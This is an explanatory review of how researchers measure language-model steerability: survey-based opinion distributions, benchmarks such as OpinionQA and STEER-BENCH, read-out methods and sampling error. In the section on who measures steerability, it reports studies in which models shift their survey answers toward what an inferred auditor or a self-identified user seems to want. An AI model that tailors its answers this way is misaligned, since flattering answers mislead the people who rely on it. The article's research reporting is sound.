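# Evaluating the Steerability of Language Models: How Closely a Conditioned Model Matches a Target Viewpoint

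## What steerability is and what measuring it involves

Steerability is how closely a language model's answers match those of the person or group whose viewpoint it has been told to take. Researchers usually measure it with opinion surveys, because surveys provide both fixed questions and a record of how real people answered them. Steerability research is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. It belongs to the branch that starts from the fact that people's values differ.

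A 2017 American survey asked how much the ease with which people can legally obtain guns contributes to gun violence. The options were "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". Pew Research Center's *Bipartisan support for some gun proposals, stark partisan divisions on many others* reports that 39% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats chose one of the first two options. Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017) reports that 15% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats chose "a great deal". An evaluator can ask a model the same question with nothing else in the prompt, ask it again with an instruction to answer as a Republican, and check whether the second set of answers resembles the Republican one. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sets out this procedure for some 1,500 survey questions, and much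 later work follows it.

A language model can have a "set of answers" to one question because it gives a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. If the prompt ends with the gun question and four lettered options, some of that probability falls on each letter. Suppose A gets 0.36, B 0.20, C 0.16 and D 0.08, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens that don't answer the question. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.80, gives 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%. These percentages are the model's opinion distribution. The opinion distribution for Republicans is the share of Republican respondents who picked each option, so the two are directly comparable. The line about answering as a Republican is a persona prompt, and it shifts the model's percentages.

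Most models in everyday use have gone through post-training. A model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, and its developer then trains it further on examples of good replies and on human ratings. Post-training turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, but it can also distort opinion distributions. One OpenAI model that Santurkar and colleagues tested typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for questions where people disagree even within one political party. That model is long obsolete, but *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that post-trained models still struggled to adapt to information in the prompt, a task at which models without post-training did very well.

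### The parts of a measurement

In the gun example, the target is Republicans, the reference answers are Pew's percentages, and the conditioning is the persona prompt. Other studies condition a model by showing it examples of the target's answers, or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on such answers. The read-out method is how the evaluator gets a distribution from the model. The evaluator can use token probabilities, ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages outright. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to October 2026, warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. Finally, a score measures how well the model's distribution matches the reference distribution.

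A steerability score means little without baselines. The obvious one is the same model answering the same questions without a persona. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), an audit of political slant, uses this as the control for five ideological personas. A human baseline is just as useful. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) score one sample of real respondents against another, which shows how much error even a perfect simulator would have from sampling alone.

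The default model is a less neutral baseline than it looks. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models who was probably asking them a bare survey question, and 94% of the replies described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear on 30 highly partisan questions, the models in 75% of cases named the option that Democrats favour. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's report about its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it actually reasons. Still, a prompt with no persona seems to imply an audience, and the distance from "default" to "Republican" partly depends on that audience.

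### Movement and closeness

Researchers use the word "steerability" for two different quantities. Santurkar and colleagues use it for how similar the conditioned model's opinion distribution is to the target group's. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) similarly defines steering as any method that tries to bring a model's outputs closer to a specific target distribution. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) use the word for how far prompting can move a model's behaviour from its baseline, and their steerability indices require no survey of real people.

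These quantities can conflict sharply. The table below shows how three imaginary models answer the gun question. Each percentage is the combined share for "a great deal" and "a fair amount". Only the Republican figure of 39% is real.

| Model | No persona | As a Republican | Distance moved | Gap to real Republicans before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 65 points | 31 points | 34 points |
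| B | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 31 points | 6 points |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 1 point | 1 point |

The Republican persona shifts Model A's answers the most by far, but leaves them further from real Republicans' answers than they were without it. The shift is in the right direction but too large. Nearly four in ten Republicans blame easy legal access at least a fair amount, while Model A puts that share close to zero. Model C has the smallest final gap, but the persona did not change its answers. If it also gives 40% when told to answer as a Democrat, it will miss the Democratic figure by 36 points.

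Wu and Bodhwani propose a check that catches both failures. Choose a measure of distance D between two distributions, and compute

Δ = D(default, target) − D(conditioned, target).

A positive Δ means that conditioning brought the model closer to the human answers. Model A gets −3 points, Model B gets +25 and Model C gets 0. Because Δ measures only improvement, it ranks B above C even though C is closer to the target, so an evaluator should report both Δ and the final gap.

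Real models also overshoot as Model A does, though less severely. Bang and colleagues gave three current models the demographic profiles of real respondents and found that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the gap between real ones. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three, produced the largest gap, so a more capable model does not necessarily match its target better.

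In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) measured both movement and closeness on the same models, using questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. They placed each set of answers on two scales from 0 to 10, one for feelings about the environment and one for beliefs about it. Movement was the average distance from the model's default position when the prompt assigned a professional role, such as "You are a CFO". Closeness was the distance between the model's answers and the real positions of five groups identified by the survey, from committed environmentalists to populist opponents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved further than GPT-5.2 (1.68 against 1.28) but was about as far from the real groups (2.25 against 2.29). Grok 4.1 moved the most, at 2.03, and came closest, at 1.95. Three models are too few to establish a relation between movement and closeness, and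 the comparison is loose because the two scores use different personas.

A steered model can miss its target in more than one way. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make a passage harder to read, and split the error into two components, moving the text by the wrong amount in the requested direction and making changes that nobody requested (side effects). The distinction also applies to opinions. In the simulations by Bang and colleagues, answers on unrelated subjects such as climate policy and veterans' health care were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as they are among real people. Giving a model a party label seems to also shift its opinions on issues that have rather little to do with party among actual Republicans and Democrats.

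### Three kinds of pluralism

Training a model toward the average human preference treats disagreement as noise. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected to this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and defined three ways a model could reflect disagreement instead. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model gives responses that faithfully reflect a specified attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

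Under Overton pluralism, a reply about guns would set out the case for blaming gun violence on legal access and the case against. Under steerable pluralism, the model would argue whichever side it was asked to. Under distributional pluralism, with the American public as the target population, a hundred separate replies would divide between the two sides in roughly the same proportions as the public does.

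In their 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani keep all three definitions but make them stricter. Sorensen and colleagues counted an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it was suggestive or if significant parts of the population agreed with it. Wu and Bodhwani require viewpoints that people have voiced or vetted. For steerable pluralism, they require the output to be faithful to the condition, not merely to change. They also require every claim to name the people whose judgments define success, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but a model gives the first group 0.2 and the second 0.8. The overall share is 50% for both the humans and the model, although the model is off by 60 percentage points on each group. The model would succeed if judged against the whole population, but it would be useless for simulating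 a member of either group.

The gun test belongs to two of these categories. It tests steerable pluralism because it names a group, and distributional pluralism because it compares shares. It fits both because the members of its target group disagree with one another. If the target is a strict ethical theory, there may be only one faithful answer to a given dilemma, but a faithful representation of Republicans has to include their disagreement. A model that always gave the majority Republican answer would be steerable in a weak sense, but it would misrepresent 39% of the party.

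### Who measures steerability, and whether more of it is better

A personalised assistant has to adapt to the person using it, so makers of personalised products care how closely a model matches a target viewpoint. Models sometimes adapt without a persona prompt. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered statements typical of one party's voters into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers followed the politics the statements implied.

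Survey simulation is more demanding because the match has to hold for every group. A researcher gives a questionnaire to hundreds of personas instead of human respondents, perhaps to test its wording or to guess how the public will react to a message. The match often fails for some groups. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that three models, when predicting 340 people's answers on vaccine safety, all did worse on Republicans than on Democrats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, with an average error of 1.62 scale points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

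Auditors of political slant care how much a model's answers shift with the prompt, because a model whose answers shift easily has no single slant to report. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, even though the models had not been told to play a Republican. Adjusting answers to please the user in this way is called sycophancy, and it closely resembles what a persona prompt does on purpose. The two effects differ at least in size. In the German study, GPT-5.2 moved more when assigned a role (1.28) than when the user claimed that role (0.74), whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved more when the user claimed the role (1.93) than when assigned it (1.68).

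A high steerability score is not necessarily desirable. Santurkar and colleagues describe their metrics as a probe and caution against optimising them indiscriminately. They write that steering helps personalisation but could also worsen polarisation and create echo chambers, and that closely matching a group's racist views is undesirable. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) goes further and treats steerability as a vulnerability. It compares a model's support for rights-limiting measures under two prompts, one favouring government power and the other individual rights, and treats a larger difference as a sign that the model is easier to manipulate. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted this steering in English but much less in other languages.

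Matching a target group more closely can have drawbacks. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small open models to 13 American demographic groups. The most effective training method improved the match for every group, but it widened the gap between the groups the models had matched best and worst before training. Sycophancy also changed, in a different pattern for each group, on test questions that gave no hint of anyone's identity.

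Sorensen and colleagues argue, however, that a model fixed on one set of values is of little use to people who do not share them. They accept that some attributes, such as hate speech, should perhaps be off limits and that broad labels invite stereotyping, but they want models to be more steerable within an acceptable range.

The echo-chamber worry also assumes that the model takes the user's own side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 American partisans talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Afterward, participants had more accurate beliefs about their opponents and rated them 4.3 points warmer on a 100-point scale, though in a later experiment most of the increase in warmth faded within a week. The chatbots were not especially accurate. On a five-point scale of support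 for green consumption, the Republican bot scored 3.08 while real Republicans averaged 3.73, and the Democratic bot overstated Democrats' support. Democrats still learned from the Republican bot because their own beliefs about Republicans were even less accurate.

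## Choosing the target viewpoint and the human answers to compare with

The gun example targeted Republicans because Pew had already asked them the question. Many evaluations start from whatever survey is available, but the choice of target limits what a score can mean. A model that matches Republicans as a group may still be very poor at predicting an individual Republican's views.

| Target | Reference answers needed | What a close match shows |
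|---|---|---|
| Demographic group | A survey with enough members of the group | The model reproduces the group's mix of opinions, though not necessarily any member's |
| Country | A national survey | The model reproduces the national mix, though perhaps not that of any region or minority |
| Online community | Members' answers, or posts from which to infer them | The model picks answers typical of the people who post there |
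| Cluster of like-minded people | A survey in which the same people answered many questions | The model reproduces a shared outlook, whatever the members' age or party |
| One person | Many answers from that person, some held back for the test | The model predicts that person |
| Stated opinion or trait | None, only statements that express it | The model can take up the position |

A stated opinion or trait is the only target here that needs no respondents. For a trait such as agreeableness, Miehling and colleagues use one list of statements that express it and a second list of statements that express its opposite. They put a few statements into the prompt as principles, then ask the model a further question to see whether its behaviour has changed. This can show that a model adopted a position, but not that people who hold it would answer the same way.

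### Groups and countries

Santurkar and colleagues built their dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of survey respondents. The dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, and each poll had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Pew also records respondents' age, income, religion, party and other traits, so an evaluator can compute separate reference answers for 60 groups. Because a model gets each question separately, Santurkar and colleagues rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones and dropped those whose wording depended on a previous answer.

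A group's opinion distribution on question q is the weighted sum of its members' answers:

D(q) = Σ w(h) × F(h, q)

F(h, q) is 1 for the option that respondent h chose and 0 for every other option, and the weights w(h) add up to 1. Pew supplies weights because some kinds of people are harder to recruit than others. Suppose people under 30 make up 30% of a population but only 20% of the sample, and 60% of them choose an option that 40% of older people choose. The raw share is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%. The weighted share, which counts people under 30 at their true 30%, is 46%.

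For countries, the usual source of human answers is GlobalOpinionQA, introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The reference for each question is the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that these national figures hide variation within a country. For example, an even split could mean that every region is divided or that two regions hold opposite views.

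National figures can still show that a model's portrayal of a country's people is crude. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". Among real Russians, about 31% chose "morally unacceptable" and 42% chose "morally acceptable".

Both datasets focus heavily on politics and social values. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) wanted opinions that reveal a person's politics less directly, so they collected the NYT Book Opinions dataset for *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They took 235 books from a *New York Times* list and recruited 346 people through a crowdwork website. Each person read summaries of 26 books and rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read each one. The target groups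 are Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

### Online communities

Some communities have no survey, but their members write a great deal. For *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) used posts and comments from 2024 on Reddit, a site divided into topical forums called subreddits. They chose 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children, and identified topics that both subreddits in each pair discussed. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a sample of comments from both subreddits with the subreddits' names removed. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions and selected the answer that fitted each community. The benchmark has about 5,500 questions.

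GPT-4o's selections are called "silver labels" because gold labels would come from people. A model scores a point when its answer matches the silver label for the community it is meant to represent. Chen and colleagues report that human experts scored 81% and the best of 13 models scored about 65%. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, are now well out of date.

The gap between 81% and 65% is hard to interpret. The human annotators, four volunteers familiar with Reddit, chose between two options, while Chen and colleagues' example for models has at least three. For the human check, they also report a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.815 between the annotators' pooled answers and the silver labels. If the 81% is this kappa, the annotators' accuracy was higher, at about 91% if the two options were equally common.

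The benchmark tests whether a model's answers match GPT-4o's account of what a community thinks, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may favour models that resemble GPT-4o. It also accepts only one answer per community, even though members may disagree, so a high score would not show that a model can reproduce the distribution of their opinions.

### Like-minded people and single persons

People in the same demographic group can hold very different views. For example, 39% of Republicans put at least a fair amount of blame on easy legal access to guns. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) therefore group people by their answers, using collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend what similar customers bought.

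The method gives each of OpinionQA's 18,339 respondents a list of 16 numbers, and each question another list of 16. To predict an answer, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to people's real answers, expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. With two numbers instead of 16, a person with (0.9, 0.2) and a question with (0.8, 0.5) would give a predicted answer of 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, near the top of the scale. People with similar numbers tend to have similar opinions, even if they answered different questions. Li and colleagues used these numbers to sort the respondents into six clusters.

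Each cluster mixes demographic groups, though two lean Republican and four lean Democratic. In one of the Republican-leaning clusters, 23% blame easy legal access to guns a great deal or a fair amount, while Pew reports 39% for Republicans as a whole. However, Li and colleagues put the share for the whole population at 85%, which is higher than Pew's figure for either party. Their shares are therefore unlikely to be a simple tally of Pew's respondents, and may include answers that the algorithm predicted.

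It is also unclear that clusters make much better targets than parties. The headline improvement of 57–77% is for a trained method that uses each individual's own numbers, compared with ordinary prompting. When the same method used the average numbers of a person's cluster, it predicted 54–56% of that person's answers correctly, only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points better than when it used the average for their party. The four models were small and are now obsolete, but the comparison suggests that the six clusters add little information beyond party. Clusters also have no names that an evaluator can put into a prompt.

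Individuals' own numbers did better, at 60–62%, but targeting a single person requires many answers from that person. For people not seen in training, one model's accuracy rose from 41% with one known answer per person to 59% with 100. The evaluator also needs further answers from the same person for the test. Datasets such as Twin-2K-500, which has about 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people, can provide them.

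### Sampling error

Reference answers are themselves estimates. If a share p of a group would choose an option, a random sample of n members will typically miss that share by

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 60% of a subgroup would choose an option and a survey samples 100 of its members, the survey's estimate has a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. About 95 such samples in 100 will give a figure between 50% and 70%. A model that gives exactly 60% can therefore easily look 5 points off, and one that gives 55% can look perfect. Halving the error takes four times as many respondents.

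Many reference samples contain far fewer than 100 people. Santurkar and colleagues include Muslims and Hindus among the 22 groups in their steering test. Each makes up roughly 1% of American adults, so the smallest Pew poll would contain about 25 of each, and the typical error would be almost 10 points. NYT Book Opinions has about 18 ratings per book from each group, which gives an error of 11.5 points. Weighting also increases the error because it makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If it cuts the effective sample from 100 to 67, the error rises from 4.9 to 6 points.

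An evaluator who averages over many questions can correct for the survey's sampling error. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, subtract the expected squared sampling error from the model's squared error. If the typical gap between model and survey is 7 points and sampling accounts for 4.9, the model's own error is √(7² − 4.9²), or about 5 points.

A model's accuracy can also be expressed as the size of the random sample of people that would have the same average squared error. By this measure, 16 models tested on 961 questions from seven survey programmes estimated a country's opinions only about as well as polls of 6 to 23 people.

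### Which questions to ask

A question on which groups agree cannot show whether a model is steerable. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans support some policy, and a model answers 79% whatever persona it gets. Its answer is within one point of both parties. On the gun question, where the figures are 76% and 39%, the best single answer for both parties is 57.5%, which misses each by 18.5 points. In a test with nine questions of the first kind and the gun question, the model's average error would be 2.75 points, which looks excellent even though the model ignores the persona.

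Santurkar and colleagues measure steering on 500 questions where the groups frequently disagree. Meister and colleagues use 100 of those questions and another 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, those on which countries differ most. Choosing contentious questions is sensible, but a score on them is a poor guide to how the model would do on a whole survey. When samples are small, some of the largest observed differences are also partly due to sampling error, so selecting them makes the groups look further apart than they are.

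The same problem arises in choosing groups. For men and women, Bang and colleagues found that using the whole population's result as the prediction was as accurate as a sample of 179 respondents, while asking the best model about the group directly was only as accurate as a sample of 34. A model could therefore score well on men and women without capturing how they differ. Across all twenty groups in their test, which also included parties and ideologies, the population result was only as accurate as a sample of 15. *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets, also found that models did worse when simulating specific demographic groups.

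Subject matter also affects how steerable a model appears. Meister and colleagues found that models were harder to steer on books than on OpinionQA's questions, although some of the error on books must be noise from the small number of ratings. In STEER-BENCH, models did well on diet and religion and badly on music and technology, where communities differ more in taste than in ideology. Both results suggest that a test made up of political questions will overstate how steerable a model is on other subjects.

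### Old answers and leaked answers

OpinionQA's newest answers date from July 2021, and its gun questions largely from 2017, so a model may score lower for describing today's Republicans correctly. Opinion can shift quickly. Bang and colleagues looked at 44 questions that one American poll repeated in autumn 2026, usually within about two weeks, and found that the earlier result predicted the later one as accurately as a sample of 286 of the later poll's respondents would. This is far better than any model managed unaided, but less accurate than a current survey of a thousand people.

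A second drawback of old surveys is that the model's training data may include their results. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make recall look like an ability to represent people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with a survey published in March 2023, seven months before the model's training data ended, and could not rule out leakage.

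Asking a model whether it remembers a survey's results is a weak test of whether it was trained on them. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, researchers asked three models to state the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, if they genuinely recalled them. All three said in every run that they did not. But a model that cannot recite a table may still have learned from it, and the researchers note that their check does not cover exposure to individual respondents' answers.

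Comparing scores across surveys can reveal signs of memorisation. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Memorisation could explain this gap, so they also tested the models on 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all the models had finished training. The models ranked in almost the same order as before and were worth 7 to 49 respondents, more than on the older surveys. Memorisation therefore does not explain most of their performance, though the new polls were also easier because most came from the United States and Western Europe.

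Recent data is the best protection against test data leaking into a model's training data, but only until later models train on it. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) added a survey on the 2025 German election because older German data might have leaked. Chen and colleagues chose Reddit posts from 2024 for the same reason, but newer models may well have been trained on them.

### The American and English-language bias

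OpinionQA covers only the United States and is only in English. Reddit's users are also mostly English speakers. GlobalOpinionQA covers more countries, but unevenly. Meister and colleagues kept only countries with at least 600 entries, which left 19 of 138. Results from well-surveyed countries don't carry over to the rest. On GlobalOpinionQA and the main African and Latin American survey programmes, the best model that Bang and colleagues tested was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents.

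*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) takes its human reference answers for 12 Asian countries and territories from three weighted Pew surveys focused on religion. Pew interviewed people in their own languages but published the questions only in English, so Shankar and colleagues paid translators to put them back into languages such as Hindi, Khmer and Sinhala. Several people translated some of the same questions to check that their versions agreed. The translation work cost $125 in total, so expense is not a good reason to test only in English.

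On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, GPT-4o mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. By contrast, religion was among the easier subjects in STEER-BENCH, which compares American-style online atheism with Christianity. A model's performance on a subject in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on that subject in another.

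It is less clear whether asking in the local language helps. Durmus and colleagues found in 2023 that asking questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring their model's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. Shankar and colleagues found that local languages reduced the distance from human answers on religious questions for three small open models. The largest reduction was about 31%, for Sinhala in Sri Lanka, but the same switch made almost no difference on a second measure of distance.

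## Giving the model the viewpoint and recording its answers

Once an evaluator has a target and a set of human answers, they must tell the model whose answers to give and get a distribution of answers from it before scoring. How they get the distribution matters more than it appears to, because the same model can do much better than uniform guessing with one method and much worse than uniform guessing with another.

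### Ways to condition a model

Santurkar and colleagues used three kinds of persona prompt, which they call QA, BIO and PORTRAY. The table shows roughly how each would look for the gun question, along with a fourth method that uses real survey results. The percentages in the last row are invented.

| Method | Text placed before the gun question |
|---|---|
| QA | "In politics today, do you consider yourself a: A. Republican, B. Democrat, C. Independent, D. Something else. Answer: A" |
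| BIO | "In politics today, I consider myself a Republican." |
| PORTRAY | "Answer the following question as if you were a Republican." |
| Few-shot | "Republicans answered a related question as follows: yes 30%, no 70%." |

QA presents group membership as the answer to an earlier survey question, in the pollster's wording. BIO presents it as a sentence that a respondent might write, and PORTRAY instructs the model to pretend to be a member of the group.

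Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that seemingly trivial differences between such prompts can affect the result. They collected prompts from 47 papers and sorted them by how the model takes on the role and how the prompt signals the group. The role can be given by direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through an interview in which the persona has already stated her gender and ethnicity. The group can be signalled with a plain description, with category labels ("a person of gender 'female'"), or with a name ("Ms. Hernandez"). Combining these gives nine prompt types, which they tested on five open models with 100 OpinionQA questions.

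For OLMo-2-7B, the model that matched people best, the interview format cut the average distance from human answers from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt used descriptions or labels. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. With names, the distance was 0.14 in all three formats. Names did reduce stereotyped wording when the models wrote descriptions of themselves, but the case for using names in surveys seems weak. Some surnames common among Black Americans also misled models into writing about people living in France.

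Few-shot conditioning names the group and gives the model evidence about it. In one example from Meister and colleagues, the question is whether Gen Z expects driverless vehicles to cause more or fewer deaths and injuries. The prompt first reports that 69% of Gen Z had heard a lot about the vehicles, 65% expected less traffic in major cities, and 78% expected many drivers to lose their jobs. For each test question, Meister and colleagues found the ten most similar questions and kept the five with the most distinct answers, so that near-duplicates would not reveal the result.

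These examples improved the match for four of the five models tested, all except GPT-3.5. For example, when rating books with only a persona prompt, the models put 13% of Democrats in the "very unlikely to read" category and 25% in "very likely". The real figures were 33% and 12%. Five examples greatly narrowed the gap. However, a few-shot score partly measures how well a model extrapolates from the group's known answers, so a sensible baseline is a simple statistical prediction from the group's answers to the same five questions.

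To represent one person, an evaluator can fill the prompt with hundreds of that person's earlier answers or a long biography. A trait in such a prompt may have much less influence than it does alone. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, inserted single traits into full profiles and found that they kept only 2 to 10% of the effect they had in a short prompt. The models were small and had no post-training, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial assistants. But an evaluator who has tested the label "Republican" in a one-line prompt shouldn't assume that it works the same way inside a page of biography.

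Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) presents a method that uses a small set of survey answers to adjust a model's token probabilities. Its premise is that models are poor at predicting exact percentages but good at identifying how people with different backgrounds differ. On five public surveys, the method could produce estimates closer to the true distribution than the training data were. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that such training carries over imperfectly to new items from the same domain. It can also have side effects. For example, models trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost creative ability. A later section covers models fine-tuned on one person's answers.

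### Three ways to get a distribution

To read **token probabilities**, the evaluator ends the prompt where the answer letter should come and requests a single token. The software returns the logarithm of each likely token's probability, so the evaluator converts these back into probabilities before rescaling those of the answer letters, as in the first section's gun example. This takes one short call per question, but not every company lets customers see the probabilities. The reported probabilities can also depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the software draws a token. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found that all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reported probability was on one letter at a temperature of 0, so they used a temperature of 1.

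To get a **sequence of samples**, the evaluator asks for many simulated answers in one reply, for example 30 letters such as "ABBBAABDDBAC…", and counts each letter. A reply with 14 As, 8 Bs, 5 Cs and 3 Ds gives 47%, 27%, 17% and 10%. Each letter is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the estimate is coarse even if the model samples perfectly. A common alternative is to ask for one answer at a time in many separate calls. The model then can't see its earlier answers, which makes a large difference.

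To get **stated percentages**, the evaluator asks the model to write out the whole distribution, such as "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 15%, D: 10%", and rescales the figures if they don't add up to 100. This works with any model that can follow the format. However, the stated figures may not match the answers the model would give if it had to choose. A model might state that 40% of Republicans choose A and still answer B every time someone asks it to answer as a Republican.

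### A coin with a known bias

If a model's survey answers match a group's poorly, the model could have the wrong idea of the group, or the method of recording answers could distort a correct one. Meister and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the model the right answer. They told GPT-4 the probability that a biased coin would land heads, asked it to simulate a flip, and recorded the token probabilities for H and T. These token probabilities were often far from the probability they had given it. The results were much closer when GPT-4 wrote out 30 flips in one reply or stated the probability of heads.

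Stating the probability is an easy test because the model can copy the number from the prompt. Success on the 30-flip sequence is more interesting, but it doesn't show that the model can produce a properly random flip, because a model that has written seven heads in a row can adjust for them by writing more tails.

Later work on newer models supports this reading. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw from 15 probability distributions. One was equivalent to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. When a model produced 1,000 flips in one reply, the share of heads was off by 0 to 16 percentage points. When it produced them in 1,000 separate calls, eight of the 11 models were off by 27 to 32 points, about the error a model would make by answering "heads" every time. With separate calls, ten of the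 models failed the paper's statistical test on all 15 distributions.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same weakness in a more practical task. They told Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. The least-inspected server got between 0.1% and 3.4% of the inspections instead of 25%. Changing the temperature did not fix the problem in their other sampling tests. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that the size of the bias in coin flips depends on how the prompt phrases the odds.

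Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. When Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, the post-trained model OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% of its probability on 3. The version without post-training gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%. An assistant that always gives its best answer is useful for most purposes, but its answers don't reflect the range of views in a divided public.

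These results are a serious problem for any study that asks the same question a thousand times with the prompt "answer as a Republican", because nearly all the replies may give the answer the model rates as most common. The problem is less severe when each call describes a different person, because differences between the profiles can produce some of the disagreement. A study that needs random draws from one group can ask the model for percentages and use ordinary software to make the draws.

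### The 2024 benchmark

Meister and colleagues then compared the read-out methods on real opinions. Their benchmark covers OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and NYT Book Opinions, and conditions models with a persona, either alone or with five examples. The score is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match, so lower is better. The models are now obsolete, but the differences between columns are still instructive.

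| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363. GPT-4 does clearly better than that when scored on its stated percentages, and much worse when scored on its token probabilities. It ranks as the least steerable of the three models tested with token probabilities, but as the most steerable of the three by the other two methods. An evaluator using only token probabilities would have missed this.

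Adjusting the temperature after the fact brought GPT-4's token-probability score down to 0.273 but barely helped Llama 3, which scored 0.469. Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that best fitted the human answers, so 0.273 is optimistic. Adjusting the temperature also cannot change which option a model rates highest or, as Zhou and colleagues point out, fix the ordering of groups. In their survey tests, models identified which of two groups was more likely to give an answer only 57 to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

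Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the **knowledge-to-simulation gap**. It is the percentage by which the error grows when a model has to produce answers instead of stating their shares:

gap = (error of the sampled sequence ÷ error of the stated percentages) − 1

For GPT-4 this is 0.278 ÷ 0.229 − 1 = 0.21, or about 21%. It is about 44% for Claude Opus and about 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A small gap does not necessarily mean that a model did well. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the smallest gap because its stated percentages were the worst of the five, which left less room for sampling to make the results worse.

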